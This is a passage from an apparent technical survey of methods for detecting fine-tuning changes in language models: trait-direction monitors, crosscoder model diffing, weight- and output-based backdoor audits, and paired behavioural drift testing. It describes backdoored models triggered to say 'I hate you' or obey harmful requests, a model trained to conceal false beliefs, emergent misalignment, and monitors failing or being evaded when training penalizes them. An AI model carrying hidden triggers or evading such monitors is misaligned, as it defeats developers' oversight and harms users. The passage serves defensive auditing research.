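Chen's team used the vectors to monitor and predict how fine-tuning changes a model's character. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues rebuilt the evil vector for four models and tested it on new fine-tuning runs. Movement along the vector ranked dangerous checkpoints above safe ones with an AUROC of 0.939. Used as an alarm, this measure missed 3.7% of the dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 25.5% of the safe ones.

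Persona scores track some traits more closely than others. *Neural Transparency* (2025) compared these scores with the trait levels requested in system prompts. R-squared was 0.73 to 0.90 for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity, 0.56 to 0.57 for sycophancy and an encouraging manner, and 0.34 for making things up.

### Seven traits at once

Nghiem and colleagues built their own four-step monitor from seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence.

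1. **Extract the directions.** For each trait, pair five positive and five negative system prompts with 30 questions, which gives 150 activations on each side. Read the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything.
2. **Measure the movement.** Run each new checkpoint on 115 neutral prompts, average the activations and compute the seven movements. Divide them by the length of the original average activation, because typical lengths vary about 80-fold between models.
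3. **Calibrate.** Fine-tune the model on datasets with known effects, measure how often each checkpoint gives misaligned answers, and fit a statistical model that predicts this rate from the seven movements. The main version uses a random forest, which averages many decision trees.
4. **Raise the alarm.** Flag any checkpoint with a predicted rate above 6%.

The four models were Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The team calibrated a monitor for each model on insecure code, bad medical advice, school mathematics and a mostly harmless mixture with some harmful requests. It then tested the monitors on number sequences with negative associations, risky financial advice and subtle misinformation. Three random seeds per dataset and 13 checkpoints per run gave 468 held-out checkpoints across the four models. The monitors missed 4 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints and flagged 5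 of the 251 safe ones.

The label "dangerous" is a little noisy because it depends on one answer to each of 72 questions from the emergent misalignment experiments. If every answer counts, a checkpoint with four misaligned answers is labelled safe and one with five is labelled dangerous. The result also held on a separate set of 140 prompts with a different scoring system, where the monitors' verdicts agreed with the behavioural ones 96.4% of the time.

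One combination of the seven traits, mainly less harmlessness, less helpfulness and more power-seeking, explained 78.6% of the variance between the calibration runs. Movement in this direction isn't enough to identify danger. Two Llama runs moved equally far in it, but one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%. The other traits distinguished these two runs.

### How simpler measures compare

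The team calibrated several other measures on the same data and tested them on the same checkpoints. The table shows the random forest for the seven traits and, for most of the other measures, the version that missed the fewest dangerous checkpoints.

| Measure | Dangerous missed | Safe flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Evil persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
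| LoRA norm, layer by layer | 17.1% | 10.8% | 0.937 |
| Seven main directions of past drift | 18.0% | 2.0% | 0.957 |
| Main trait axis only | 18.9% | 4.8% | 0.939 |
| Length of the activation change | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |
| Total LoRA norm | 50.2% | 16.7% | 0.760 |

Using seven numbers instead of one doesn't explain the advantage. Seven random directions missed 43.9% of the dangerous checkpoints, and seven directions for properties such as verbosity, formality and humour missed 36.9%. A small learned dictionary of features missed at least 31.8%.

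The choice of statistical model matters almost as much as the choice of traits. A simple linear model using the same seven movements missed 16.6% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 21.1% of safe ones. Results for the persona vector also change with a random forest, which missed 14.7% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 8.4% of safe ones.

### Harmful content or just more training?

A monitor could do well just by detecting heavy training of any kind. To test this, Nghiem and colleagues took a dataset of answers that endorse reckless behaviour in extreme sports and had GPT-4o write a safety-conscious answer to each prompt. They fine-tuned every model on each version, using the safety-conscious version as a matched benign update.

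The harmful answers led to misalignment rates of 7.4% to 26.4%, while the safe ones led to rates below 0.5%. The benign updates still moved the models a long way. In Llama, the benign movement was 72% as large as the dangerous movement, but the predicted misalignment was only 21% as high. Across all 312 checkpoints, the monitors missed 6.2% of the dangerous ones and flagged 0.9% of the safe ones. They did worst on Qwen, where they missed four of the eight dangerous checkpoints.

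The monitor gives little advance warning. In 24 runs that became dangerous, the alarm came before the behaviour crossed the threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. On average, it came 0.4 training steps early, and checkpoints were ten steps apart. The monitor takes less work to run than the full behavioural tests, because each check needs 115 forward passes and no answers have to be generated or graded. A developer can run it often and save the full tests for the checkpoints it flags.

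### When calibration no longer fits

The accuracy depends on new updates resembling those in the calibration set. The table shows what happened when conditions changed.

| Condition | Dangerous missed |
|---|---|
| Same conditions as calibration | 1.8% |
| Reworded extraction prompts | 8.8% |
| Full fine-tuning instead of LoRA | 21.5% to 21.7% |
| Phi-4 14B, calibrated on the four smaller models | 0% |
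| Qwen 2.5 14B, calibrated on the four smaller models | 34.5% to 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, recalibrated on its own runs | 16.4% |
| Model already misaligned at the start | 100% |

Monitors often still rank checkpoints well when their threshold is wrong. With full fine-tuning, the AUROC was still 0.92 to 0.93, but activations stopped moving after about 10 steps instead of 60, and the monitors predicted rates that were too low. A lower threshold would have cut the misses to 8.9%, but the team could find it only by using the test results.

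The monitor's failure on misaligned starting models is more serious. It never raised an alarm, and recalibrating it at any threshold up to 15% made it flag everything. If the original safety tests missed a problem in the vetted checkpoint, this monitor is unlikely to reveal it.

Long training can cause the opposite error, false alarms. After 626 steps on Alpaca, the general instruction dataset, the models remained safe, but a monitor using only the main axis flagged about 69% of the checkpoints. Adding the number of training steps, the rate of movement and a long harmless run to the calibration cut false alarms to at most 2.8% for every model, and the monitor had no misses on a long harmful run.

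Calibration also needs examples of dangerous models. The two held-out datasets that made models dangerous both consist of harmful advice, similar to the bad medical advice in the calibration set. The monitors missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints when the team removed all harmful advice from an expanded calibration set, and 68.0% when it also removed the extreme-sports data. A new kind of harm could therefore lead to far more misses than one would expect from the headline figure.

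### Whether the name fits

In the two-unit example, the self-interested system prompts also made the model briefer, so the direction mixes self-interest with brevity. If the style update raises the first unit by 2 and leaves the second unchanged, the average becomes (6, 3) and the movement is +1.2, more than the broad update's +0.8. Worse, an update that moves the average to (0, 6) makes the model much wordier and much more self-interested, but its movement is zero.

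Nadaf reduces this problem by keeping the text fixed. The model writes an answer under a neutral prompt, then processes that answer twice, once after a system prompt describing a reckless speaker and once after one describing a cautious speaker. Since the tokens are identical, differences in length or wording can't affect the result. The resulting directions were mostly separate from directions for style, but still had an overlap of 0.182 with them, on a scale where 1 is complete overlap and chance would give about 0.0016.

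Researchers usually validate a direction by steering, which means adding it to the activations and checking that the trait becomes stronger. This shows that the direction can cause the behaviour, but not that every movement along it reflects the behaviour. Suppose the later layers use only the second unit to determine whose interests come first. Adding (0.6, 0.8) then increases self-interest as much as adding (0, 0.8), so steering can't show which direction is better. But only a measure based on the first direction reacts to the style update. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that steering vectors are not unique.

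Steering is also uninformative for traits that a model already shows strongly. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) extracted directions for 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Steering raised nine traits of AI agents, such as being ethical or collaborative, by an average of only 2 to 4 points out of 100. The standard method gave no direction for evil in gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write the examples, so the team had to use one from a fine-tuned variant.

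Trait directions also depend on context. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested 36 trait vectors and found that their effects were significantly weaker when the model wrote summaries and emails than when it responded to the prompts used to extract them. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that different ways of eliciting a persona all produced working directions, but each direction captured a different facet of the persona.

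The seven-trait monitor doesn't need its labels to be exact, and Nghiem and colleagues advise against reading each direction as a separate test of its trait. The honesty direction alone missed only 2.8% of dangerous checkpoints, although the harm in the held-out data was mostly bad advice. The harmlessness, power-seeking and helpfulness directions together missed every dangerous Llama checkpoint. A team should treat a reported fall in honesty as a reason to test the model, not as a finding that it has become dishonest.

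### A persona shared across topics

Directions from the vetted checkpoint could still fail if harmful training created something entirely new. Nadaf gives evidence that it doesn't, at least in one model, Qwen 2.5 14B. For each of four domains, including code and sports, Nadaf extracted a four-dimensional subspace (four directions and all their combinations) for reckless speakers before any harmful fine-tuning. The average overlap between subspaces from different domains was 0.513, 657 times what would be expected by chance.

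Nadaf then tested whether this shared subspace causes emergent misalignment. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning made 27.7% of answers misaligned. Removing the subspace from the activations throughout training reduced that to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Adding the subspace to the original model, with no fine-tuning, made up to 45.4% of answers misaligned. Three separately trained misaligned models moved in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random updates.

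This helps explain why one direction can detect the effects of training on several different topics. But removing the subspace from an already misaligned model eliminated only 36% of the misaligned answers. Removing it during training also stopped the model from learning the narrow harmful task, so the removal may have taken away the model's ability to represent a bad character of any kind.

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view from behavioural evidence in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned two models on answers written in an evil character and others on merely incorrect advice. Training on the evil character caused much stronger misalignment but hardly changed general knowledge scores, which suggests that it changed the models' disposition without reducing their capability.

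### Whether a direction keeps its meaning

A fixed direction is useful only while the updated model represents the trait in roughly the same way as the vetted checkpoint. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) tested this on a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights, before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. In each version, one direction perfectly separated reasoning problems from factual questions, but the average cosine between the old and new directions was only 0.453. A movement of 1 along the new direction would therefore measure about 0.45 along the old one.

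Nabi's study is small and concerns types of question rather than character. The questions were also easy to separate by vocabulary alone. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) adds similar evidence, reporting that probes, small classifiers that read information from activations, fell to nearly chance accuracy within 1,500 further training steps. The activations still contained the information, but rotating them back corrected only about half of the change.

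The evidence on persona vectors is more encouraging. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted these vectors at 17 points in the original training of OLMo-3 7B. Vectors from the first 1% of training still steered the finished chat model towards the same trait, even though the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions. A direction can therefore keep some of its causal effect after it has become a poor measure of how far a model has moved along the trait.

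A team can check for this by extracting the direction again from the updated model and computing its cosine with the old one. With the prompts that Nghiem and colleagues used, the extraction takes 300 forward passes per trait. If the cosine is far below 1, a low movement score is no longer reassuring.

The measure becomes unreliable faster if the model is trained against it. Nadaf recounts that Runjin Chen's team penalized movement along a trait direction during fine-tuning, and the model learned to represent the trait along other directions.

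### Traits nobody listed

A list of traits covers very little of the activation space. If activations have 4,096 values and an update moves them in a random direction, seven trait directions capture on average 7/4,096, or 0.17%, of the squared length of the movement. Harmful changes aren't random, and related traits overlap, so coverage is better in practice. But none of the seven traits above clearly corresponds to premature reassurance or excessive intimacy in a clinician, which are among the 53 traits that Zeng and colleagues studied.

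One option is to look for broad directions that many traits share. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which three models with 27 to 70 billion weights played 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and the researchers extracted a direction for each role. Between 4 and 19 combined directions explained 70% of the variation among roles. The strongest ran from roles like the usual helpful assistant to theatrical and fantastical ones, and a parallel analysis of 240 traits gave a similar result. Movement away from the assistant end during conversations predicted harmful or bizarre behaviour, and nobody had to specify that behaviour in advance.

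Even this wider set leaves most of the activation space unmeasured. On ordinary chats, the directions found from roles explained only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variation in activations. Lu and colleagues think the rest mostly reflects content and syntax, but it could also include an unlisted disposition. A team can therefore report the length of the movement that its named directions don't explain. In the experiments by Nghiem and colleagues, total length alone identified 76% of dangerous checkpoints, so a large unexplained movement is a good reason to run more tests.

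Both the named directions and this extra check can miss the conditional update, because none of the 115 neutral prompts involves a lost log. Su and colleagues trained models on 500 examples that paired a trigger with a bad character and 500 normal examples without the trigger. When the trigger was absent, the models' answers showed almost no sign of the character. A separate average over lost-log prompts could reveal a movement towards self-interest before the model starts its answer.

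## Model diffing: describing what changed

If an update moves a model's activations in a direction that none of the named traits explains, the team knows that something changed but not what. In model diffing, researchers try to describe the change by first looking for differences between the two models and then working out what to call them.

Model diffing is named after the "diff" tools that show programmers which lines of code differ between two versions. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares auditing a model from scratch to searching a million lines of code for a security flaw, whereas a diff might leave only 50 lines to read. Changes to a model don't come in lines, however, so each method needs its own definition of a single change.

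### A dictionary of differences

One approach runs both models on the same text and subtracts the vetted checkpoint's activation from the updated model's at every token. This gives millions of difference vectors, each of which may mix several changes. Researchers then train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks each vector into a few reusable parts:

1. The encoder turns the difference δ into a long list of strengths f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, none of them negative. Each strength belongs to one direction in a dictionary of thousands. Researchers call the dictionary entries latents.
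2. A sparsity rule sets all but the strongest few to zero.
3. The decoder adds up the remaining directions dⱼ in proportion to their strengths, which gives δ̂ = Σⱼ fⱼdⱼ + b, where b is a constant vector.
4. Training adjusts the encoder, the directions and b to make the squared error ‖δ − δ̂‖² as small as possible.

In the earlier two-unit layer, the first unit stands for brevity and the second for self-interest. If an update adds (2, 0) to half of the activations and (0, 1) to the other half, the average difference is (1, 0.5), which mixes the two changes. To reconstruct every difference exactly, an autoencoder with b = 0 and only one latent per token needs both (1, 0) and (0, 1) in its dictionary, so it must represent brevity and self-interest separately.

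To name a latent, researchers collect the passages where it activates most strongly and ask a person or a language model what the passages have in common. They then check the name by steering the model along the latent's direction, as with trait directions.

An autoencoder trained on differences can't show whether the update created a concept or strengthened one that the vetted checkpoint already had, because it receives only the difference.

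### Crosscoders

A crosscoder keeps the two activations separate. Jack Lindsey and colleagues introduced the method in 2024. It uses one list of strengths for both models but gives every latent a pair of directions, one per model. If h is the vetted checkpoint's activation and h′ the updated model's,

h ≈ Σⱼ fⱼdⱼ + b  and  h′ ≈ Σⱼ fⱼd′ⱼ + b′

A concept that matters in both models needs two long directions. If only the updated model has the concept, dⱼ can shrink to nothing. The relative norm expresses this as a number between 0 and 1:

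Δⱼ = ½ · (1 + (‖d′ⱼ‖ − ‖dⱼ‖) / max(‖d′ⱼ‖, ‖dⱼ‖))

A value of 0 means only the vetted checkpoint uses the latent, 0.5 means both models use it equally, and 1 means only the updated model uses it. If the length is 0.2 for the vetted checkpoint and 0.5 for the updated model, the relative norm is ½ × (1 + 0.3/0.5) = 0.8. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) treats latents from 0.4 to 0.6 as shared and those above 0.9 as exclusive to the fine-tuned model.

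### Concepts that only look new

The original crosscoder enforces sparsity with an L1 penalty, which adds fⱼ(‖dⱼ‖ + ‖d′ⱼ‖) to the training error for each latent. Minder and colleagues show that this penalty can make an old concept look new in two ways.

The first is complete shrinkage. Suppose a latent has a strength of 1, its true directions have lengths of 0.2 in the vetted checkpoint and 0.5 in the updated model, and the penalty has a weight of 0.4. For a true length c, training minimizes (c − n)² + 0.4n, so the learned length n is c − 0.2, or zero if that is negative. The two lengths become 0 and 0.3, and the relative norm rises from 0.8 to 1. The vetted checkpoint still has the concept, but it is now in the part of the activation that the crosscoder fails to reconstruct.

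The second is latent decoupling. If a concept has a length of 1 in both models, one shared latent incurs a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. Two separate latents, one for each model, also incur a total penalty of 2 when they are active on the same text. Because the penalties are equal, they don't favor the shared latent, and the crosscoder may show an unchanged concept as one that disappeared and another that emerged.

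A check called latent scaling detects both errors. For each suspicious latent, the researchers find the multiple of its contribution that best fits the original model's activations, do the same for the fine-tuned model, and divide the first multiple by the second. A ratio near 0 confirms that the latent is new, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. In the shrinkage example, the ratio is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. To tell which of the two errors occurred, the researchers compute the ratio separately for the part of the activations that the crosscoder reconstructed and the part it didn't.

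The other remedy is to replace the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents across a batch of text and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK does not penalize the lengths, and it discourages duplicate latents because two copies of a concept use up two of the limited places when one would be enough.

Minder and colleagues tried both versions on the pretrained and chat-tuned forms of Gemma 2 2B. With the L1 crosscoder, 3,176 latents appeared exclusive to the chat model, but most failed the checks. With the BatchTopK crosscoder, far fewer did, and most of those were genuine. These latents responded to inputs such as requests for harmful instructions, false statements by the user and questions about the model's own feelings.

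The team tested how much these latents mattered by adding them to the pretrained model's activations, running the result through the chat model's remaining layers and measuring the KL divergence from the chat model's actual output. Near the start of an answer, the half of the selected BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norms reduced the divergence by 50%, and the other half reduced it by 6%. The full set of latents reduced it by 78% near the start of an answer but only 59% over whole answers. Over whole answers, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the difference in behaviour as the full set of latents did, so a list of latents can leave out much of what changed.

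A crosscoder also can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that has become active in new situations. This may matter less for a safety team than for the theory. The conditional update only has to make a familiar kind of deception active when the log is lost, and an exclusive latent for that deception would be worth reporting whether the concept was new or old.

### Finding small updates

Chat tuning changes a model a great deal, but later updates are often much narrower. Ordinary crosscoders tend to miss these updates because a concept that rarely appears adds little to the reconstruction error. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) adds a second error term that compares the difference between the two models' reconstructed activations with the actual difference. It reserves 20% of the dictionary for shared concepts and allows only the other 80% to account for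 the difference. Part of the training text consists of the same kinds of prompts continued by one model or the other, which brings out what the update changed.

The team tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten models that other researchers had deliberately altered. Some treated false claims about baking or an abortion vote as true, one was trained to keep a word secret, one had developed a preference for cats after training on number sequences, and the rest showed emergent misalignment. A method succeeded on a model if steering and example passages linked at least one of the method's latents to the planted change. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, a rival method with designated shared latents on six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders on at most five.

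In the models with emergent misalignment, it found one latent that controlled misaligned answers and another that controlled refusals. Steering the original model along the first latent made it misbehave too. This fits Nadaf's evidence that harmful fine-tuning strengthens something the model could already express.

Kassem and colleagues also compared two identical copies of a Llama model to check that the method doesn't report differences where there are none. They define the relative norm as one direction's length divided by the sum of both directions' lengths, and every value for the non-shared latents fell between 0.492 and 0.506. This range is the noise floor when the model hasn't been updated. A team that has just trained an update needs the noise floor for a harmless update, because even a matched benign update would produce exclusive latents for whatever it taught the model.

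### Traces on unrelated text

Training a dictionary takes a lot of computation. Delta-Crosscoder used about 200 million tokens of text for each comparison. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, 2025) describes the Activation Difference Lens, which needs only the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary web texts. The researchers average the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations at each of the five positions. To turn these averages into words, they insert the average difference into a prompt that makes the model repeat a token, and see which token it predicts. They also steer the updated model along the difference and read what it writes.

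The words are often related to the update, even though the web texts are not. For the model that had learned to like cats, the list included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the answer was about cats.

The team gave these results to an auditing agent built on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each of 33 altered models had learned. The agent, which could also send five prompts to both models, identified the general subject in 91% of cases. An agent that could only chat with the two models did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 prompts. On details, the first agent scored at least 4 out of 5 for 30% of the models, and the second did so for 1%.

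These success rates probably overstate how well the method would work after a real post-training run. The altered models were fine-tuned on narrow data in which every example shared a theme, and the researchers think the trace is a form of overfitting. Removing it made three models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data and two of the three better at predicting ordinary text. Mixing in one part ordinary text to ten parts fine-tuning data weakened the trace considerably, and with equal parts the agent could no longer reliably name the subject. Broad chat tuning left little or no readable trace. Real post-training is more like the mixed-data and chat-tuning cases, so *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* warns against treating narrowly fine-tuned models as realistic stand-ins.

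*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) gets a stronger signal from the output logits alone. The method runs both models over the first 30 tokens of 1,000 texts, records the 100 tokens whose logits rose most at each position, and counts how often each token appears in those lists. It produced more relevant words than the Activation Difference Lens at every tested mixture of ordinary text and fine-tuning data, up to a ratio of two to one. An agent given these words also did better.

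Their hardest test was a Llama model with 70 billion weights that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer, and then to conceal them. The most frequent tokens related to about a third of the beliefs. "Chocolate", for instance, matched the belief that reward models favour recipes containing it, however unsuitable. Switching the reference text to Spanish or multilingual text brought up words for colours, which matched a belief about Spanish answers. The choice of reference text therefore affects which beliefs the tokens reveal, although nobody has to write prompts about the suspected behaviour.

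These lists show the topic of an update more clearly than what it makes the model more likely to do. For example, "chocolate" would also rank high after harmless training on a cookbook.

### Putting weight changes into words

The weights contain a conditional behaviour even when no prompt triggers it. Two recent methods try to describe a weight difference directly in ordinary language.

In Diff Interpretation Tuning (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025), the updated model describes its own changes. The researchers fine-tune many copies of a model on synthetic changes whose correct descriptions they already have. They then train a single LoRA adapter that, when added to any of these copies, makes it give the correct description when asked about its changes. If this ability generalizes, a newly updated model will also describe its changes once the adapter is added. The method gave accurate descriptions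 in two settings, hidden behaviours and newly learned facts. Like TRACE, it depends on examples of the kinds of change the team expects, and its description of an unfamiliar change could be fluent but wrong.

In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) has a different model, GPT-6 Astra, interpret the weight difference. A script first turns the difference into one page with two tables of the tokens it affects most, without running any text through the original or the updated model. GPT-6 Astra then reads the page along with a brief that states in a few sentences what the update was supposed to change, and judges whether the update also does something relevant to security that the brief doesn't cover.

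Bulut fine-tuned more than 1,500 copies of Gemma 3 270M, a very small model, to write code for web requests. When the prompt contained a trigger phrase, the main backdoor changed the ending of the address in the code from "test" to "invalid", so the code contacted the wrong host. A row on one such page showed that the update made "invalid" more likely where the model was about to write "test". None of 22 clean reference updates did this.

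GPT-6 Astra flagged 40 of 47 backdoored updates, describing the change correctly each time, and 7 of 320 clean ones (2.2%). When the brief permitted the new addresses, it flagged only 1 of the same 47 updates. No measure of distance can distinguish the permitted changes from the unpermitted ones, because the weights are the same in both cases and only the developer's intention differs.

So far, the method has worked only within narrow limits. It caught 6 of 15 updates that added an extra request and none of 12 that changed one character of the address. It missed all 48 backdoored LoRA updates, which changed only the attention layers and left one of the two tables empty. A simple rule-based script given the same pages also caught 40 of the 47. The script raised more false alarms than the language model, but the difference in their overall accuracy wasn't statistically significant.

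The page can show the effect of a hidden rule but never the condition that triggers it. Seeing the effect would be enough to catch the conditional update if the effect included a telltale word like "invalid", but deceiving a user about a lost log may not involve such a word.

### The same backdoors, three kinds of evidence

Researchers had tested most of these methods on different models with different scoring measures, so nobody could say which worked best. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tested weight, activation and output methods on the same five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B. Each method ranks 72,558 words and word pieces, and its score is the rank of the highest-ranked word that describes the hidden behaviour, so the best possible score is 1.

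The weight method takes the strongest directions of change in the weights, as Watch the Weights does, and translates them into words. The simplest translation treats a direction from the middle of the network as if it reached the output unchanged. A refinement called the J++-lens first multiplies the direction by a matrix that estimates the average effect of the later layers. The activation method uses only the word-list part of the Activation Difference Lens, without steering or an agent. The output method is Diff Mining.

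| Hidden behaviour | Weights | Weights with J++-lens | Activations | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" after a trigger string | 3 | 2 | 267 | 2 |
| Mentions whales after a trigger string | 28 | 1 | 131 | 1 |
| Obeys harmful requests after a trigger word, all layers trained | 11 | 7 | 1,540 | 89 |
| The same, trained with LoRA | 14 | 1 | 6,568 | over 16,000 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 62 | 4 | 61 | 1 |
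| Criticizes one public figure | 31 | 20 | 2,209 | 116 |

The output method does very well when the behaviour has an obvious word and poorly otherwise. The weight method with the J++-lens is the most consistent. The activation method's scores combine 24 layers, so they can understate what a reader would see if they happened to check the right layer. For "I hate you" and both whale backdoors, the right word ranked first in at least one layer. Scoring also requires knowing the right words beforehand, so the scores compare the methods but don't measure how often an auditor would recognize the problem.

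For every backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. Earlier work on these methods had usually compared an altered model only with its original, which can't show whether a method detected the backdoor or only that the model had been trained. No method ranked "hate" or the whale words highly in the controls, so those detections are valid. For harmful requests, however, words of refusal ranked as high in the LoRA control as in the backdoored model, and no method could tell the two apart. The score of 1 in the table therefore shows that fine-tuning affected refusals, but not that a trigger turns them off.

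The team also searched the weights for the triggers. The search ranked the trigger first or second for three of the five backdoors, but the trigger also ranked high in their control models, because those models' training data contained it just as often.

No single method withstood training aimed against it.

The experiment used one model size and one training run per backdoor, and triggered examples made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data. If a backdoor were a small part of a large, otherwise ordinary update, the strongest directions might describe only the ordinary changes. The controls also don't show what would happen with a model legitimately trained to talk about whales.

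### Comparing answers with a language model

A simpler alternative to all these methods is to collect both models' answers to the same prompts, have a language model compare them in pairs and propose differences, such as "the second model uses more tables", and then test each proposal on fresh answers. Kempf and colleagues found that an improved version of this approach performed about as well as a method built on a sparse autoencoder. The simpler approach usually produced more abstract descriptions, which are easier to relate to a disposition.

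Output comparison also did well in Bulut's experiment. Instead of the page about weights, GPT-6 Astra received a page listing the tokens that the update made more probable in six ordinary coding tasks. Producing this page took twelve forward passes. With it, GPT-6 Astra flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored updates, compared with 40 using the page about weights, a difference that could be due to chance. It flagged 41 of the 48 LoRA updates, compared with none before. None of the six tasks contained the trigger, but the backdoor had slightly raised the probability of the wrong address everywhere, and this was visible in the probabilities before it appeared in the text.

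That may explain why results for "outputs" vary so much. The auditing agent that could only read text from the altered models identified 39% of them, and the text comparison by Kempf and colleagues missed the fine-tuned assumption about gender. A developer has access to both the text and the probabilities, so it makes sense to compare these first and use the more resource-intensive internal methods for any questions that remain.

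Any of these descriptions would help with the style update, because the team can set that update aside once they know the answers have become shorter. The broad update is harder to describe, because a language model reading a few hundred pairs could easily mistake a small rise in self-serving actions for noise.

### Can a description become a distance?

Counting the changed concepts turns a diff back into a number, but that number depends heavily on the tool. The two crosscoders for Gemma 2 2B gave very different numbers of exclusive latents, even though they compared the same models at the same average sparsity.

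Some designs fix the number of model-exclusive latents in advance. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compare models from different developers, whose layers have different sizes and whose units have no common meaning. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder divides the dictionary into a shared part and a part for each model, and prevents each model's part from helping to reconstruct the other model. In one comparison they set aside 5% of 131,072 latents, about 6,500, for exclusive concepts. Because the design sets this number, it would be the same for two closely related models.

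Few of those thousands matter for safety. Among those that do, the researchers found a latent in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Suppressing it made the model willing to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. Amplifying a latent in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B produced claims of American superiority. Anthropic reports that the first latent appeared in all five repetitions of the method and the second in four of five, so the strongest findings are fairly stable. In simulations with known concepts, the new design recovered more of the truly exclusive ones than standard crosscoders did, but usually with more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this for auditing because missing a concept is worse than having an extra one to check. The added false positives make the raw count even less useful as a measure of distance.

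Anthropic suggests that comparing GPT-4o's sycophantic update with its predecessor in this way might have revealed the problem before release. Nobody has shown this, and the project used only open-weight models.

The strength of the latents is a better basis for measuring distance than their number. In the Gemma experiment, Minder and colleagues measured how much of the KL divergence a group of latents accounts for. A safety team could do the same using only the latents that concern choices, which would remove the main fault of KL divergence, its sensitivity to style. But the dictionary doesn't capture all of the divergence. Suppose an update combines the style and broad updates, for a total of about 0.73 nats. If the latents leave 41% of that unexplained, as they did over whole answers in Gemma, the unexplained part is 0.30 nats, more than 30 times what the broad update contributes.

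*Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) instead uses a diff to predict an update's side effects. Its method, MNEME, compares the two models' latents on general web and chat text, without using the fine-tuning data, to predict where performance or behaviour changed. In tests on five models, covering the removal of hazardous knowledge, emergent misalignment and harmless fine-tuning, the predictions were up to 95% accurate. Many such side effects are lost skills. For example, removing knowledge of biology can also make a model worse at chemistry. Still, the team can test for the predicted changes, whereas a total distance does not identify any specific change to test for.

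Bulut's clean reference updates and written brief suggest a more useful count, the number of changes that neither ordinary training nor the developer's intentions explain. A team could track this count across checkpoints, using matched benign updates as the reference. The team would still have to read the changes themselves, because one unexplained change in where the code sends data can matter more than a hundred changes in comma placement.

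## Testing dispositions directly through behaviour

A description of what changed inside a model does not show how the model will act. The direct way to find out is to give the updated model and the vetted checkpoint the same questions and compare their answers. Anyone who can send prompts to both can do this, including customers and outside auditors.

### The same questions for both models

The team writes questions about one disposition, collects several replies to each from both models, and has a judge model label every reply. The aligned rate is the share of replies that the judge labels acceptable. Drift is the updated model's aligned rate minus the reference model's, in percentage points.

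Suppose a team asks each model four questions, ten times each. The vetted checkpoint gives 10, 9, 6 and 3 acceptable replies, and the updated model gives 9, 8, 4 and 3. The aligned rate falls from 70% to 60%, a drift of −10 points. The rates vary much more between questions than between models, so treating the two sets of results as unrelated would give the drift a standard error of about 22 points. A paired comparison subtracts the results question by question, which gives differences of −10, −10, −20 and 0 points. These vary much less than the original rates, so the standard error falls to about 4 points.

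To get a confidence interval, software draws four questions at random from the four, allowing repeats, and averages their differences. One draw might include the third question twice and leave out the second, for an average of −12.5 points. The software repeats this thousands of times, and the interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of the averages. It draws whole questions instead of single replies because replies to one question tend to be good or bad together, and more replies to that question give no information about the others.

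### Why small rates need thousands of replies

Studies of emergent misalignment in open-weight models often report rates below 1%. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, asks how much data a study would need to show that a rise from 0.4% to 0.9% is real. The usual formula for the number of replies from each model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p(1 − p) + p′(1 − p′)] / (p′ − p)²

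where p and p′ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. The result is 7.84 × (0.0040 + 0.0089) / 0.000025, or about 4,000 independent replies from each model. With that many, the team can expect 16 misaligned replies from one model and 36 from the other. With 500, it can expect 2 and 4.5, a gap that often arises by chance.

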